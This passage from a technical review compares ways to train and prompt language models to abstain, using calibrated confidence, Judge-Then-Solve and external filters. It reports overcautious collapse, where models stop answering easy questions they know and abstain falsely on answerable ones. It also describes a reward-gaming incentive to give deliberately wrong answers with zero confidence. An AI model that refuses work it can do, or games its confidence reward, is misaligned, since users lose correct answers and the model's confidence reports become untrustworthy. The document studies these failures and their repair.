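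Training also loses information at the opposite extreme, when every response in a group is an answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that, under its scoring rule, raising the penalty for errors then lowers every reward in the group by the same amount. Subtracting the group's average reward cancels the change. A group needs both answers and abstentions for the model to learn how heavily errors are penalized.

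Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse with Qwen2.5 models on trivia questions. They followed 500 questions that were not in the training data and that the 1.5-billion-parameter model could nearly always answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from only the hard training questions, and the median stayed at 1.000, which showed that the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

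A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps. It didn't start again for about 6,000 more steps, longer than most developers would wait. In both tests, the model's first token determined whether it answered or refused, so the results might differ for free-form refusals.

### A trained confidence score as the repair

Che and colleagues' repair is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and also produces a confidence *c*, and a program applies the threshold only after training. With *Y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

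$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which is best on average when *c* equals the true chance of being right. The model always answers and reports a confidence, so training cannot lead it to give the same refusal to every question.

The constant α has to be greater than 1. If it were 0, a model with a 30% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.79 by honestly reporting 0.30, but it could earn 1 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting 0. With α = 2, the value the researchers used, the honest attempt earns an average of 1.39 and the deliberate mistake still earns 1.

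For the smaller model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The larger model reached 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. The researchers used a small classifier to read confidence from the model's internal state. They didn't test confidence that the model states in words, which might reflect how committed the model is to an answer more than whether the answer is correct.

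The repair is consistent with the reported successes of *TruthRL* and *TIAR*. Both use a penalty of 1, so GRPO's distortion of the penalty makes no difference, and answering everything may not lose points on their training questions. A developer can check for the risk of collapse before training by running the original model on the training questions. The risk exists if the average reward for always answering is lower than the reward for abstaining.

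### Models that detect missing information and answer anyway

AbstentionBench found that reasoning models sometimes express doubt and still give a definite answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this in two open models, Qwen3-30B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A language model read each reasoning trace and judged whether the tested model had recognised that information was missing.

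| Model | Training or prompt | Detected | Abstained | Abstained, as a share of detected | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | none | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 2,606 |
| DeepSeek | prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% | 715 |
| DeepSeek | plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% | 1,765 |
| DeepSeek | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 349 |
| Qwen | none | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 2,839 |
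| Qwen | prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 960 |
| Qwen | plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% | 1,200 |
| Qwen | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% | 343 |

(The paper's text gives a detection rate of 77.8% for Qwen after plain reinforcement learning, which would leave a wider gap.)

Without extra training or prompting, both models abstained on only about 40% of the questions where they had detected missing information. This resembles the weak late correction in Nguyen and colleagues' commit-abstain circuit. Accuracy-style rewards suppress abstention, but plain reinforcement learning that rewarded abstaining on questions with missing information narrowed the gap between detecting the problem and abstaining. A prompt telling the model to check first whether it had everything it needed worked about as well, without any training.

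Judge-Then-Solve, the paper's own method, makes the model write a verdict on whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model has to stop and abstain. The researchers teach the format with 1,091 worked examples, then reward verdicts that match the final response. After detecting that a question is unanswerable, the model abstains nearly 100% of the time, largely because the format requires it. The remaining errors occur when the model fails to detect that a question is unanswerable, which still happened on 27% of Qwen's questions, no fewer than with the prompt.

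The method also caused false abstentions. On answerable questions, DeepSeek's share of right answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8% and Qwen's from 97.5% to 93.4%. However, both models' responses were, on average, at most half as long as before.

Gu and colleagues also measured the entropy of the token probabilities on questions with missing information. It averaged 0.3594 for the original model, 0.3886 after plain reinforcement learning and 0.6251 with Judge-Then-Solve. If they used natural logarithms, 0.3594 is about the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and 0.6251 is about the entropy when the probabilities are 0.68 and 0.32. The higher entropy was concentrated around words about the missing information. They conclude that Judge-Then-Solve preserves uncertainty and uses it to trigger abstention.

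The averages alone don't establish this, because average entropy could rise even if the model's uncertainty about the missing information stayed the same. A long solution contains many tokens that are almost certain, such as copied numbers, and Judge-Then-Solve leaves most of the solution out. Still, the original model's low average entropy suggests that an external fallback based on average token probability would miss many of these errors.

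### Choosing between prompting, training and a fallback

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares all three approaches using Qwen3-14B and one scoring rule. With a threshold *τ*, a right answer earns 1 − *τ*, a wrong one loses *τ* and an abstention earns 0. The calibrated filter, an external fallback, prompts the original model to judge whether its answer is true and recalibrates the probability of "True" on 500 graded questions. The trained selector replaces that probability with a score from a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,000 graded answers. Results are averages over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, and the coverage and error rates are for TriviaQA.

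| Method | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Points per 100, TriviaQA | Points per 100, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.12 | −27.86 |
| Best of four reinforcement learning variants | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.91 | −2.25 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.42 | −3.08 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.25 | −1.20 |

The selector did best, and its training runs were shorter than those of the reinforcement learning variants. Each selector run took about 38 minutes on one small machine, after nearly two hours of shared preparation, while each reinforcement learning run took about two hours. The reinforcement learning results varied so much between runs that the researchers couldn't tell whether any of their changes helped. Raising the requested threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the best variant's coverage by only two points.

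Recalibration made a large difference to the filter. With the raw probability of "True", it let through 71% of answers and lost 7.5 points per 100 questions. At the 0.85 threshold, however, the calibrated filter let through only two of 2,000 answers. No method beat always abstaining on NQ-Open, because the researchers had calibrated and trained everything on TriviaQA. Automatic grading rejected some correct answers, but correcting the grades of those the researchers reviewed didn't change the ranking of the selector and the filter.

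The result covers one model and short factual questions. For a new system, access usually narrows the choice first.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | any chat model | usually one call per question | the model ignores the threshold, or declines too much |
| Fallback on log-probabilities | log-probabilities of the answer | graded questions, little extra computation | confident errors pass |
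| Fallback on agreement between samples | any chat model | several calls per question | repeated errors pass |
| Trained selector | weights of the scoring model | thousands of graded answers, a scoring step per answer | poor scores on new kinds of question |
| Supervised refusals | weights of the answering model | graded questions, fine-tuning | refusals spread to known facts |
| Reinforcement learning | weights of the answering model | many sampled responses, graded during training | constant abstention, or none |

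If only a chat interface is available, a developer can start with a prompt and add a check for agreement between samples if too many errors remain. If log-probabilities are available, the fallback based on them takes the fewest resources to test next. A selector uses only the question and the answer, so in principle a small open model could score answers from a closed one, although this comparison didn't test that.

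Training the answering model makes more sense when the problem is unanswerable questions, which token probabilities are poor at identifying, or when the system must use a small model and a single call. Even then, the developer should first try putting a few worked examples in the prompt or telling the model to check for missing information. Each of these methods produced much of the improvement in one of the studies above, without any training.

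The approaches also differ in how easily a developer can change them later. If mistakes become twice as harmful, a fallback or selector needs only a new threshold. A model trained to abstain may need a new reward and another training run, then new tests of whether it abstains on questions it could have answered correctly in subjects outside the training data.
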